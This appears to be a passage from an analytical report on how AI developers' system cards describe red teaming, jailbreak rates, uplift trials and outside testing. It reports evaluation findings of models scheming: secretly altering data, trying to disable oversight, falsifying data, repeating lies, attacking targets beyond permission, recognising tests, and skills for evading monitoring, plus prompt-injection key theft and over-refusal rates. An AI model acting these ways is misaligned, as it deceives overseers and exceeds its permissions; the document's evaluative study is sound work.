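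However, Meta doesn't give the number of teams or their scores. It says a preliminary study and a statistical power analysis showed that the sample was large enough, but without the number of teams, readers can't work out how large an effect the study could have missed. Anthropic published enough detail about its trial with Claude Opus 4 for readers to see that it was small and imprecise.

Meta's red team, by contrast, tried to get Llama 3 to break its rules, and found various ways to do so. The team included specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and the content of particular national markets, and it partly used automated attackers that could hold a conversation. Longer conversations generally led to more harmful answers. The model was also weaker in languages with little safety training data, though its answers there were often too poor to be useful. Meta describes this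 work only in words, with no count of testers, hours or successes, and so gives less detail than it did for Llama 2.

Without the separate headings, a reader might take "no significant uplift" to mean that the red team had found nothing significant. The finding is about what people could do with the model's help, and it is compatible with the red team's success in getting forbidden answers.

Other writers use red-team terms for uplift studies. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls the 100 participants in an OpenAI uplift study "red-teamers". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports 527 "red teams" in its own randomised trial. Participants in an uplift trial play attackers who use the model as an assistant, whereas Meta's red team attacked the model itself.

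### When users have the weights

Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could download Llama 2's weights, the numbers set during training. Llama 3 was also an open-weight model. People with the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor their use or close their accounts. They can also leave out any separate safeguards and train the model further until it stops refusing requests.

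Meta released one such safeguard, a classifier called Llama Guard 3, alongside Llama 3. It reduced violations by 65% on average across Meta's tests, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. The 65% figure is useful to a business that wants a well-behaved chatbot and will switch the classifier on, but it is almost no help in judging the risk from a person planning an attack, who will leave the classifier off.

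For an open-weight model, a jailbreak test mainly shows how the model behaves for people who haven't altered it. To judge the risk from a determined attacker, readers need a capability evaluation, preferably on a version that the developer has trained to be harmful. Llama 3's uplift studies are therefore more relevant to the decision to release it than its red teaming. Meta doesn't say in its account of the weapons study whether the participants' models still had their refusal training. If they did, and refused some requests, the study could have underestimated the help available to someone willing to remove that training.

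Red teaming before release is also the last chance to fix that version of an open-weight model. When red teamers find a jailbreak in a model that runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can repair it the same week. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, an outside test of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that nobody can patch copies people have already downloaded, and warns that attackers can reuse a single fixed attack across many requests. The developer can release a safer version, but the old one remains available.

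### Three kinds of red teaming for Muse Spark

In 2026, Meta moved to a model that users could not download, Muse Spark, which runs inside the company's assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, leaves out malicious fine-tuning on the assumption that users have no access to the weights, which is reasonable unless someone steals them.

The report is more than 150 pages long and uses "red teaming" for at least three activities. The results below are for Meta AI in its Thinking mode, with the product's safeguards in place.

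| Activity | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated "red teaming pipeline" | Meta | Harmful answers to 52% of 202 forbidden requests |
| FORTRESS, under "third-party red teaming" | Scale AI | Average risk score of 24.0, where lower is safer |
| Human red teaming | HandshakeAI | 9 of 58 attempts succeeded |

Meta's pipeline first makes each request plainly, then tries increasingly elaborate attacks, and finally uses an AI attacker that can converse for up to five turns. The pipeline stops when an attempt succeeds. The model has already received about 70 single messages by the time the AI attacker takes over, so the 52% rate reflects many attempts.

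Muse Spark without the product's safeguards did better, at 44.6%. Meta traced the difference mainly to the product's system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the assistant how to behave. These instructions made the assistant more willing to help, including with some requests it should have refused. Before launch, Meta rewrote the prompt and brought the product's rate down from 63% to 52%, which was still worse than the rate for the model without the safeguards.

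The result also depends heavily on the attacker. In a separate test with 600 requests for help with cyber misuse, which used only a fixed set of attack templates, Muse Spark failed on 9.0%, the lowest rate of the models Meta compared. Against the pipeline's adaptive attacker, it failed more often than Claude Opus 4.6 (31.7%) and GPT-5.4 (37.6%), but less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (81.7%). Meta defined violations using its own content policy, which may have disadvantaged models trained under other companies' rules.

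Scale AI's contribution was independent of Meta, but it used FORTRESS, a benchmark with a private set of requests and a scoring guide for each. HandshakeAI's contribution was the only one of the three in which people invented attacks as they went along. Its testers spent about 149 hours on a few versions of the model and the product, and Meta agreed that all nine successful attacks they reported against Meta AI Thinking were real failures.

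Nine failures in 149 hours is 0.06 per hour, the measure Meta used for Llama 2, or one every 16 or 17 hours. This rate isn't comparable with Llama 2's much higher 0.45, because Llama 2's testers counted individual prompts, while each of HandshakeAI's attempts was a series of revisions that took 1.62 hours on average. The 58 attempts account for only about 94 of the 149 hours, so the testers must have spent the rest on other work, perhaps on other versions. Using 94 hours gives one failure roughly every ten hours.

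After Meta made fixes, HandshakeAI retried 34 lines of attack that had worked against earlier versions. Its testers adapted the old prompts instead of replaying them, and only two of the 34 succeeded. This is better evidence that the fixes worked than replaying the old prompts would be, though it covers only ideas the testers already had.

HandshakeAI prioritized sexual crimes, violent crimes, non-violent crimes and self-harm, so the exercise is not good evidence about chemical and biological weapons, where Meta rated the unprotected model as high risk. For those risks, Meta relied on other safeguards and on refusal tests, in which the product refused 98.0% of a set of biology requests.

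### Muse Spark 1.1 and a test that changed

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (9 July 2026) covers a version that outside developers can build into their own software. Its attack success rate on the pipeline's set of requests was 0.5%. Compared with the 44.6% from April, this would suggest that Meta had cut the rate almost ninetyfold.

But the July report gives the original Muse Spark a rate of 25.2% on the same benchmark, and Gemini 3.1 Pro a rate of 51.0% instead of 81.7%. Both rates fell sharply in ten weeks, which suggests that Meta had changed the attacks or the scoring. The fair comparison is between the two July rates, 25.2% and 0.5%, which still show a very large improvement.

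The two activities that the July report labels "third-party red teaming" are both benchmarks, FORTRESS and Gray Swan's collection of stored attacks on agents. The report's contents list no human exercise like HandshakeAI's. Gray Swan measured these success rates for indirect prompt injection:

| Attempts | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 66.6% | 23.8% |

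Meta's own test of coding agents produced a far worse result. The attacker hid instructions in project files and could keep revising them. It stole a planted password-like key in 24.2% of cases with one attempt and 68.2% with five. This attacker was more adaptive than the one behind the 0.3% result, but Meta files the test under robustness rather than red teaming, so a reader who looked only for "red teaming" would miss it.

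### xAI's late card for Grok 4

A developer that publishes no account of red teaming may have done none, or may have done some without reporting it. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. A week later, Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company claimed to have run internal evaluations but had published no system card. At that point, the lack of a system card did not show that xAI had skipped testing.

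xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. It describes evaluations of the model's potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies and its dangerous capabilities. Publishing them in August doesn't prove that xAI had finished them by 9 July. Customers can also learn something from a distributor: Microsoft's *Grok 4* page, which refers readers to xAI's card, says that Microsoft's own tests found lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks than for other models it offered.

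xAI's later documents describe testing, though they don't rely much on the word. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company explains that it used Grok to apply "different adversarial attacks" while training the filters that block dangerous requests. Many developers would call that automated red teaming. The card also gives scores for evaluations, including one in which a second model judges whether Grok refused a set of forbidden requests. Each request is a single message, so this shows less about persistent attackers than a multi-turn test would.

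xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) uses the term when it cites the Frontier Model Forum's "red-teaming protocols" as an industry practice that xAI refers to and reviews each year. This passage is about standards and doesn't report red teaming of any particular model.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, promises methods and results for malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. The card for Grok 4.5 has a different emphasis. xAI says there that its "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities, so that readers know where it is most useful. This is the nearest the company comes to explaining why a card might say little about attacks. In August's card for Grok 4.6, xAI states that, unless it says otherwise, its results come from the final deployed version, a detail that OpenAI left unclear for the red teaming of o1.

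### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral AI, a French company, publishes the weights of many of its models. Its *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* page introduces the model by its size, training hardware and intended uses. NVIDIA also distributes the model, and its card, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the testing data as "Undisclosed" and tells businesses to do additional testing for their own uses.

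ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 model card* summarises Mistral's document for a newer model as covering technical specifications, access, pricing and licence terms. Going by that summary, Mistral claims no red teaming, describes no attacks and gives no safety figures. "Undisclosed" is accurate here because it leaves open whether Mistral did any testing, but it doesn't explain why the information is missing.

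DeepSeek's omission of red teaming is easier to establish. The eight-page card that DeepSeek (2026) published for its V4 models in April covers their architecture, licence, uses and training data. It doesn't report any red teaming, describe an attack, give a safety score or explain why these are missing. The only tests it mentions are checks for personal information in the training data. The longer technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has evaluation chapters on standard benchmarks and practical tasks such as Chinese writing, search and coding, but no heading for safety.

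DeepSeek may still have done safety testing, and a company that trains a model to refuse some requests has presumably checked whether it does. But DeepSeek released V4's weights under a licence that lets people modify and redistribute them, so its customers take on the model's weaknesses without a list of the ones DeepSeek knew about.

Open weights let outsiders test a model themselves. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on rented processors and reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science benchmark to confirm that it had set the model up correctly. FAR.AI attacked the model's safeguards and found them brittle. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless its developer sells or grants them access. Even with open weights, though, only DeepSeek can say what it tested before the release.

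## Outside testers under different labels

Before a closed model comes out, outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. Six organisations do much of this work. METR tests how well models complete long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio studies biological risks, and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) tests skill at cyberattacks. The other two, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies. Developers variously call this outside testing red teaming, external evaluation or assessment.

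### Four exercises in the o1 card

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. The "External Red Teaming" section of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes red teaming as "open-ended discovery for possible risks" by experts, but only one of the four exercises it covers fits this description well.

In that exercise, members of OpenAI's network of outside red teamers chatted with o1 and GPT-4o side by side, without knowing which was which, and explored whatever risks they thought important. OpenAI counted only conversations in which at least one reply seemed unsafe. The testers rated o1 safer in 60% of these and GPT-4o safer in 28%.

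Gray Swan also hosted a jailbreaking challenge, limited to violence, self-harm and malicious code. Attempts to get harmful text succeeded slightly more often against o1 (6%) than against GPT-4o (about 3.5%). OpenAI explains that once participants got past o1's refusals, it wrote longer and more detailed answers, so more of them crossed the automatic grader's threshold. A reader could therefore cite this section of the card as evidence that o1 was either more or less safe than GPT-4o.

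Apollo ran a narrower test of whether o1 could scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals that its developers or users don't share. Apollo gave o1 a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, then let it discover that the developer or user wanted something else. The model secretly altered data to suit its own goal in 19% of cases and tried to disable what it believed was its oversight in 5%. When it wasn't told to pursue the goal strongly, the rates were 6% and under 1%.

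METR tested o1 on long tasks in a virtual computer environment. With simple supporting software, o1 seemed to do worse than the best public model. After METR adapted the software, o1 did better than that model and about as well as people given two hours per task.

Both Apollo and METR were doing capability evaluations, in which the researchers had decided beforehand what to measure.

### New names for the same work

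OpenAI listed METR's and Apollo's work on GPT-4o under "third party assessments", then four months later put their work on o1 under red teaming. It later described the same o1 tests as work with "third party assessors", and mentioned red team assessments separately, in its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, part of a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a post inviting researchers to apply for access to new models, mentions external red teaming and "collaborations with third-party testing organizations" in the same sentence, and it is unclear whether the second is part of the first. The company had been just as inconsistent about the Alignment Research Center's test of GPT-4 in 2023.

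OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a post from November 2025, sets out a clearer scheme with three forms of third-party assessment:

- independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods
- reviews of OpenAI's methods
- probing by subject experts, who try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys

OpenAI's 2025 post distinguishes red teaming, which stress tests specific safeguards, from independent evaluations, which it describes as "open-ended". The o1 card had used that term for red teaming. Under the newer definition, Apollo's and METR's work on o1 would not count as red teaming.

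A review of methods may involve no outside testing. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained one to be harmful to estimate the worst an attacker could do with it. Few outsiders have the computing power and expertise to repeat this, so OpenAI showed outside reviewers its procedure and results and asked for recommendations. The review was useful because it changed the final procedure, but it isn't independent evidence of what the model could do.

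| Organisation | Model or system | What it did | Developer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4o | Tested the model on autonomous tasks | Third-party assessment |
| METR | o1 | Tested the model on long computer tasks | External red teaming |
| Apollo | o1 | Tested the model's ability to scheme | External red teaming |
| Apollo | GPT-6 Astra | Looked for deception and sabotage | External evaluation, in "red-team environments" |
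| UK AISI and CAISI | o1 | Measured skills in hacking, biology and software | None, as OpenAI left the results out of the card |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Anthropic's classifiers | Tried to get past them | Red teaming |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated situations in which the model might attack outsiders, and measured abilities that could help it evade monitoring | External evaluation |
| CAISI | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Tested biological risks | Red teaming |
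| SecureBio | ChatGPT agent | Tested a helpful-only version | External assessment, including manual red teaming |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Measured biological knowledge and skills | External evaluation |
| SecureBio | GPT-6 Astra | Measured refusals with safeguards on | External evaluation, in the section on red teaming for jailbreaks |
| Irregular | GPT-6 Astra | Set offensive hacking challenges | External evaluation |

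### Irregular and SecureBio on Astra

Irregular tested Astra on three sets of challenges. The largest, FrontierCyber, requires a model to find and exploit weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra also solved nine of ten longer attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. OpenAI accurately labels these results "External Evaluations".

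Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, meaning systems with strong protections. OpenAI's own findings were more alarming. Its staff had Astra try to attack a widely used browser, and after 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Twelve hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level refers specifically to hardened systems, so the most direct support for that rating came from OpenAI's own testing.

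OpenAI may have found more than Irregular, the outside tester, because it gave Astra more resources, including web access and up to 64 helper agents. Irregular's sandboxes had no public internet access, and the card gives no figure for the computing Irregular used on each challenge.

SecureBio ran capability tests on Astra with OpenAI's safety classifiers off. It also ran a safeguard test, called BioTIER, with the protections on, to see whether Astra would refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

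| BioTIER result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra was stricter than Sol with both harmful and harmless requests. It still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, and it refused almost one in 20 harmless ones, while Sol refused one in 100.

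OpenAI puts this test in its section on red teaming for jailbreaks but doesn't mention anyone using a jailbreak. As described, the test measures how the system responds to requests, not how well it resists people trying to trick it. The section's evidence about resistance to attackers comes from the four private firms' work.

### The institutes' own report on o1

In 2024, two government institutes, US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI, tested o1 before its release and described the tests in a joint report dozens of pages long. OpenAI left their results out of the o1 card, so the only cybersecurity findings in it are OpenAI's own.

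OpenAI rated o1 a low cybersecurity risk and reported that the model solved 13% of OpenAI's own professional-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each. But when US AISI tested o1 on 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, it solved 45% within ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best of the other models tested.

The two figures can differ without either organisation having made a mistake, because the challenges were different and so was the software that let the model use tools. OpenAI had also removed challenges that a model could solve by copying textbook examples. US AISI's challenges were public, so o1 might have seen some of the solutions in training. But a reader who knew only the 13% would think o1 was much worse at hacking than a reader who knew both figures.

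The two institutes' results also differed. On UK AISI's easier challenges, o1 solved 79% and the best other model solved 90%. On a harder group, both models solved 46%. In US AISI's tests, o1 led by ten points, but that is a difference of only four challenges, so it could be partly luck.

US AISI and UK AISI were also more cautious in their conclusions. They write that nobody should take their results as showing whether o1 is "safe or appropriate for release". They tested a version of o1 that did not have all the protections OpenAI planned and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The staff ran their tests, fixed the problems they could, and ran the tests again. They still expected users, who would have more time, to find ways to get better performance.

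OpenAI also warned in the card that its tests give only a lower bound on what the model could do. But it had to turn its results into a risk rating and a decision, while the institutes could decline to give a verdict.

In METR's case, the card's summary included the tester's doubts. METR had said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the abilities of o1-preview, an earlier model. When METR tested o1, OpenAI reported a similar warning and METR's reasons for it. One reason was that about 70% of the failures METR observed seemed spurious, often because the model hadn't used the tools correctly. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks and 42 of those failures are spurious, its true score could be anywhere from 40 to 82, depending on how many of those 42 tasks it would otherwise have completed.

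### Who chose the questions

"External" testing can mean that an outside organisation brings its own questions or that it runs ones the developer has picked. For Astra, UK AISI designed a new test based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects. The test gave Astra a difficult simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 where they ruled it out more clearly.

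UK AISI notes that Astra often suspected the environment was a simulation, so these results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real situations. Still, a developer that only asked outsiders to repeat its existing tests might have missed the problem.

Refusal scores can depend heavily on which requests the tester chooses, as SecureBio's test shows. On OpenAI's own biology refusal test, described earlier, Astra scored 99.8% on severe requests and 97.0% on "dual use" ones, which have both harmful and legitimate purposes. On SecureBio's test it scored 82.9%, even though SecureBio tested a version with safeguards. The most likely reason is that SecureBio decided for itself which requests Astra should refuse, and OpenAI's policy may allow some of them. If so, the gap reflects a disagreement about what Astra should refuse, and readers would need to see the requests to decide who was right.

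Two organisations can use nearly the same questions but score them differently. OpenAI gives Astra 55.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio excludes the questions Astra refused and reports 57.8%. If OpenAI's two figures differ only because of refusals, applying SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's results would give about 60%, so most of the spread comes from the scoring rule.

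### Early versions and short deadlines

Testers often have to work on an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, a version saved during development. The blogger thezvi presumed that METR had used the final model, even though his post, *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the card's tests were run on the wrong versions. Many less careful readers will probably make the same mistake.

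Dates can also be confusing. The o1 card gives two periods for red teaming. The one mentioned earlier, from August to mid-September 2024, seems to concern o1-preview, while red teamers had versions of o1 itself from October until early December. OpenAI's testing of o3, its next major reasoning model, may have been better in this respect. The company reports in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. It names METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside labs it has worked with, but doesn't say who received which version.

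OpenAI gave Apollo three days to test Astra, and for two of them Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Given this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

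UK AISI was also short of time. It measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, such as solving hard maths problems without writing out its reasoning. But it couldn't finish its tests of Astra working as an agent, and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall.

### Payment and permission to publish

The Astra card's sections on Irregular, SecureBio, Apollo and UK AISI do not mention payment. In the November 2025 post, OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline. It pays them directly or covers the cost of using its models. OpenAI also says that payment never depends on the results. The post discusses work with UK AISI and CAISI separately from third-party assessments, so the offer may not apply to either body.

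OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

The contract's terms, which are themselves confidential, go further than that explanation. One excerpt requires testers to get OpenAI's written approval before using their work for research and academic publication, and it doesn't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. "Confidential Information" includes the outputs of any version that isn't publicly available at the time of publication, and anything the tester discovered by using it. A tester who examined an early checkpoint that was never released would therefore need permission to publish the findings even after the final model launched.

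Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a tester might otherwise reveal an unreleased product or a working attack. Under the terms in another excerpt, confidentiality generally ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial work based on publicly available versions. So a tester with that contract could repeat an experiment on the released model and publish the result without OpenAI's approval, though too late to influence the launch.

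Approval for accuracy is harder to justify, because OpenAI could publish a reply to any factual error it thinks a tester has made and let readers judge. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that were published after its review, so substantial work does get through. But it doesn't disclose how many reports it has refused or what changes it has asked for, which would show whether its power of approval matters in practice.

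Some testing doesn't depend on such an agreement. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) lists evaluations of models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many DeepSeek and Alibaba models have open weights, so outsiders can test them without permission. Such testing also counts as external evaluation, even if the developer had no part in it, but it usually can't start until the model is released.

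### Testers who come back

OpenAI argues in the Astra card that long relationships with testers improve testing, because people who have worked on several launches know its policies and safeguards and can improve their attacks over time. The argument is about the four private firms that looked for jailbreaks, but o1's testing history supports it for capability tests too. METR's first setup made o1 look weaker than a public model, and the government institutes spent part of their limited time fixing problems with tools. Testers who already know how a model behaves can spend more of a three-day window on the important questions.

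Testers who work with a developer repeatedly may come to depend on it. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on results, but that covers only the current assessment. A firm can still hope to be hired for the next model, and one with only a few large customers has an obvious reason not to annoy any of them. Testers who refuse money still need access, which the developer can withhold next time. The same is true of government institutes, unless the law gives them a right to test. Google's in-house red teamers are even more dependent on the developer.

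Familiarity with a developer's criteria can also narrow a search, because testers may concentrate on failures that meet the criteria and ignore odd behaviour that doesn't. This is a good use of their time if the criteria are right, but a newcomer would be more likely to notice what the criteria leave out.

The published findings on Astra don't suggest that its testers were timid. Apollo reported that the model sometimes repeated a lie when questioned, and UK AISI reported attacks on targets that Astra had no permission to touch. But OpenAI decided what went into the card, so these findings show only that some criticism gets published. I think developers should keep using experienced testers, provided they also bring in newcomers for each major launch and let both groups publish without having their conclusions approved. If the newcomers kept finding serious problems that the regular testers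 had missed or left out, that would be good evidence that the regular testers had become too close to the developer.

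## How to tell which activity a claim refers to

Besides who tested a model and on what terms, a reader of a red-teaming claim needs to know what the testers were trying to do, which version they had, whether its safeguards were on, how much work they did and what the developer did with the results. The table compares twelve exercises on these points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes one of them, an attack by UK AISI on the model's safeguards.

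| Exercise | Who attacked | Version | Safeguards | Aim | Effort | Form of result | What it informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50+ outside experts | Early versions | Few, then more | Find any serious risk | 10–40 hours each | Prose and chosen examples | Refusal training |
| Llama 2 | 350+ staff, contractors and vendors | Successive versions | The model's own training | Find risky answers | Hours, total not given | Failures per hour | Training of the next version |
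| GPT-4o | 100+ outside testers | Early versions to final candidates | Added in stages | Find new risks and test safeguards | Number of people | Prose and reusable prompts | New test sets |
| Claude Opus 4, expert red teaming | Deloitte's specialists | Standard and helpful-only | Refusal training on and off | Judge help with biological weapons | Three days | Written report | Stricter protections |
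| Claude Opus 4, uplift trial | Nobody | Modified for the trial | Off | Measure help with a plan | 8–10 people per group, up to two days | Ratio of scores | Stricter protections |
| GPT-5, all campaigns | 400+ outside testers | Unclear from the total | Unclear from the total | Several | 9,000+ hours | Unclear from the total | Unclear from the total |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Shade | Adaptive software | Two reasoning modes | Added ones off and on | Hijack agents | Up to 200 attempts | Success rates | Plans for a harder test |
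| Gemini 3 Pro, human red teaming | Specialists outside the model team | Not stated | Unclear | Check content policies and look for other harms | Not stated | One paragraph | Check against launch thresholds |
| GPT-5.5, cyber safeguards | UK AISI | Pre-release | On | Get past the safeguards | Six hours | One universal jailbreak | Safeguard updates |
| Muse Spark | HandshakeAI's testers | Several | On, for the result given | Draw out help with crime and self-harm | 58 attempts | Nine successes | Fixes and a retest |
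| GPT-6 Astra, internal search | OpenAI's staff and software | Model with its classifiers | On | Find universal jailbreaks | 200,000 GPU-hours for part of it | Prose, no count | New mitigations |
| GPT-6 Astra, four firms | Unnamed contractors | Model with its classifiers | On | Find jailbreaks | Not stated | None that met OpenAI's criteria | The launch summary's claim of robustness |

In every case, the developer later released the model. Most of the decisions in the last column were repairs or extra protections. Feffer and colleagues found the same pattern. All six early exercises they compared revealed problems, and none led the developer to hold the model back. Timing may be one reason, since adjusting a filter is much easier than canceling a launch at the last minute. According to *Organization Matters*, companies often red team a product after building it and just before releasing it.

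The effort column uses four units (people, hours, attempts and GPU-hours), so most of its entries can't be compared. Only the attacks on Llama 2, Claude Opus 4.5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.5 have figures that connect effort to success. The GPT-5.5 figure is especially useful because it shows that skilled people needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak.

### Seven questions in order

Readers can turn each column of the table into a question about a new claim. The aim and the safeguards are the best places to start because they determine how to read everything else. A 60% success rate indicates ability if the model was solving hacking challenges, but weak safeguards if people were trying to get past them.

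| Question | Wording that usually answers it | Wording that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Were the testers attacking safeguards or measuring abilities? | "Bypass", "universal jailbreak"; "benchmark", "uplift" | "Tested", "probed", "red teamed" |
| 2. Were the safeguards on? | "Helpful-only", "reduced refusals", "filters disabled"; "final launch configuration" | "The model" |
| 3. Which version did they have? | "Final candidate", or a named checkpoint | "Early access", "various snapshots" |
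| 4. Who or what attacked? | A named firm or attacker model, or the number and background of the people | "External", "experts", "specialist teams" |
| 5. How much did they do? | Attempts per target, or hours for one campaign | "Extensive", or a total for all campaigns |
| 6. What counted as success, and how often did it happen? | A rate, with its denominator and the grader's rule | "No egregious concerns", "satisfied launch thresholds" |
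| 7. What did the developer do with the result? | A specific change and a retest, or a risk rating | "Informed our approach", "validated our improvements" |

None of this wording is conclusive. "Jailbreak" usually means an attack on safeguards, but Anthropic taught its biosecurity experts to jailbreak a model so they could measure its knowledge. "Uplift" should mean a comparison between a group with the model and a group without it, but Anthropic described no group without the model in its 2026 biological "uplift trial". If a heading doesn't match the description below it, the description is the better guide.

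A reader should consider each question separately and record the answer as undetermined if the wording fits more than one possibility and nothing in the card, or in a document it refers to, favours one of them. For example, Google says that its automated red teaming of Gemini 3 Pro covered both safety and security, so the general aim is known, but it gives no result. Filling such gaps from a developer's earlier cards is risky because labels can change. OpenAI filed METR's work under third-party assessment for GPT-4o and under red teaming for o1 four months later.

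"Undetermined" is also different from "none reported", which is the right entry for DeepSeek's V4 card.

It also helps to note the date the card was read. OpenAI added information about safeguards to the GPT-5.5 card the day after publishing it, so people who read it before and after the change could have recorded different answers.

### The sentence in the GPT-5.5 card

In the card's introduction, OpenAI says that its testing of GPT-5.5 included "targeted red-teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology capabilities". This could mean that testers measured what the model can do in those fields, or that they attacked the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of those capabilities. The wording slightly favours the first reading, because it mentions capabilities but not safeguards.

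The body of the card describes both kinds of work, in separate parts on capabilities and safeguards.

| Work | Part of the card | OpenAI's name for it | What testers had | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, biology | Capabilities | External evaluation | Two early checkpoints, with content filters off | Capability evaluation and expert probing |
| CAISI, biology and cyber | Capabilities | External evaluation, including "probing" | A launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Capability evaluation and expert probing |
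| Irregular, cyber | Capabilities | External evaluation | Not stated | Capability evaluation |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks | Capabilities | External evaluation | A launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals | Capability evaluation |
| Public bounty, biology | Capabilities | Bug bounty | The model with its safeguards | Attack on safeguards |
| Expert campaigns, biology | Safeguards | Testing by "expert red-teamers" | The model with its safeguards | Attack on safeguards |
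| UK AISI, cyber safeguards | Safeguards | "Expert red-teaming" | The model with its safeguards | Attack on safeguards |
| Outside campaigns, cyber | Safeguards | "External red-teaming campaigns" | The model with its safeguards | Attack on safeguards |

In these two fields, OpenAI uses "red-teaming" in the body of the card only for attacks on safeguards, not for capability tests, even though some of those tests closely resemble what it called red teaming for GPT-4. For example, SecureBio held open-ended conversations with the model, and CAISI had subject experts probe its cyber skills. When the launch version refused to help, CAISI's experts used the version with fewer refusals, which suits a capability evaluation.

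The sentence in the introduction therefore most likely refers to the attacks on safeguards. OpenAI did both kinds of work, but the card doesn't call both red teaming. The introduction may use the term more loosely than the later sections do. The card's structure doesn't settle the question, because OpenAI put the bounty, which pays for jailbreaks, in the part on capabilities.

OpenAI doesn't name the experts in its own campaigns or say how many there were, how long they worked or how many attacks they tried. Both sets of campaigns used prompts and scoring guides meant to test the boundary of OpenAI's policy on the most serious misuse. In biology, sustained jailbreaking by experts made the model itself fail, but a separate classifier caught the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI says that in both biology and cybersecurity, the final configuration blocked every high-severity jailbreak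 that the campaigns had found and OpenAI had verified. This claim, like the criteria for the four firms that tested Astra, leaves out any jailbreak that OpenAI judged less severe.

UK AISI's universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI says it blocked all the verified cyber jailbreaks from "these campaigns", but that statement appears under a separate heading from UK AISI's test, so it may not cover UK AISI's jailbreak.

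The last question has an unusually clear answer. OpenAI's safety advisory group used an internal version of the cyber safeguards section in finding that the protections were sufficient. Someone who read only the introduction would learn that OpenAI had done some red teaming in cybersecurity, but not that the testers had defeated the safeguards in six hours.

### Why 4.7% and 89% can't be compared

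VentureBeat's comparison of system cards lists the attack success rate in coding after one attempt as 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 89% for GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 look about 19 times easier to attack. The article attributes the 89% to outside testing by the security companies SPLX and NeuralTrust. The 4.7% comes from Gray Swan's benchmark and isn't a coding result.

| Condition | 4.7% for Opus 4.5 | 89% for GPT-5 |
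|---|---|---|
| Tester | Gray Swan | SPLX and NeuralTrust, according to VentureBeat |
| Target | Agents using various tools | The "raw" model, before OpenAI patched it |
| Attacks | Stored attacks that had worked on several earlier models | More than 1,000 scenarios, if the figure is SPLX's |
| Success | The agent breaks one of its rules | Not stated |
| Attempts | One | One, going by the row's label |
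| Safeguards | Not stated | No safety instructions from a business, if the figure is SPLX's |

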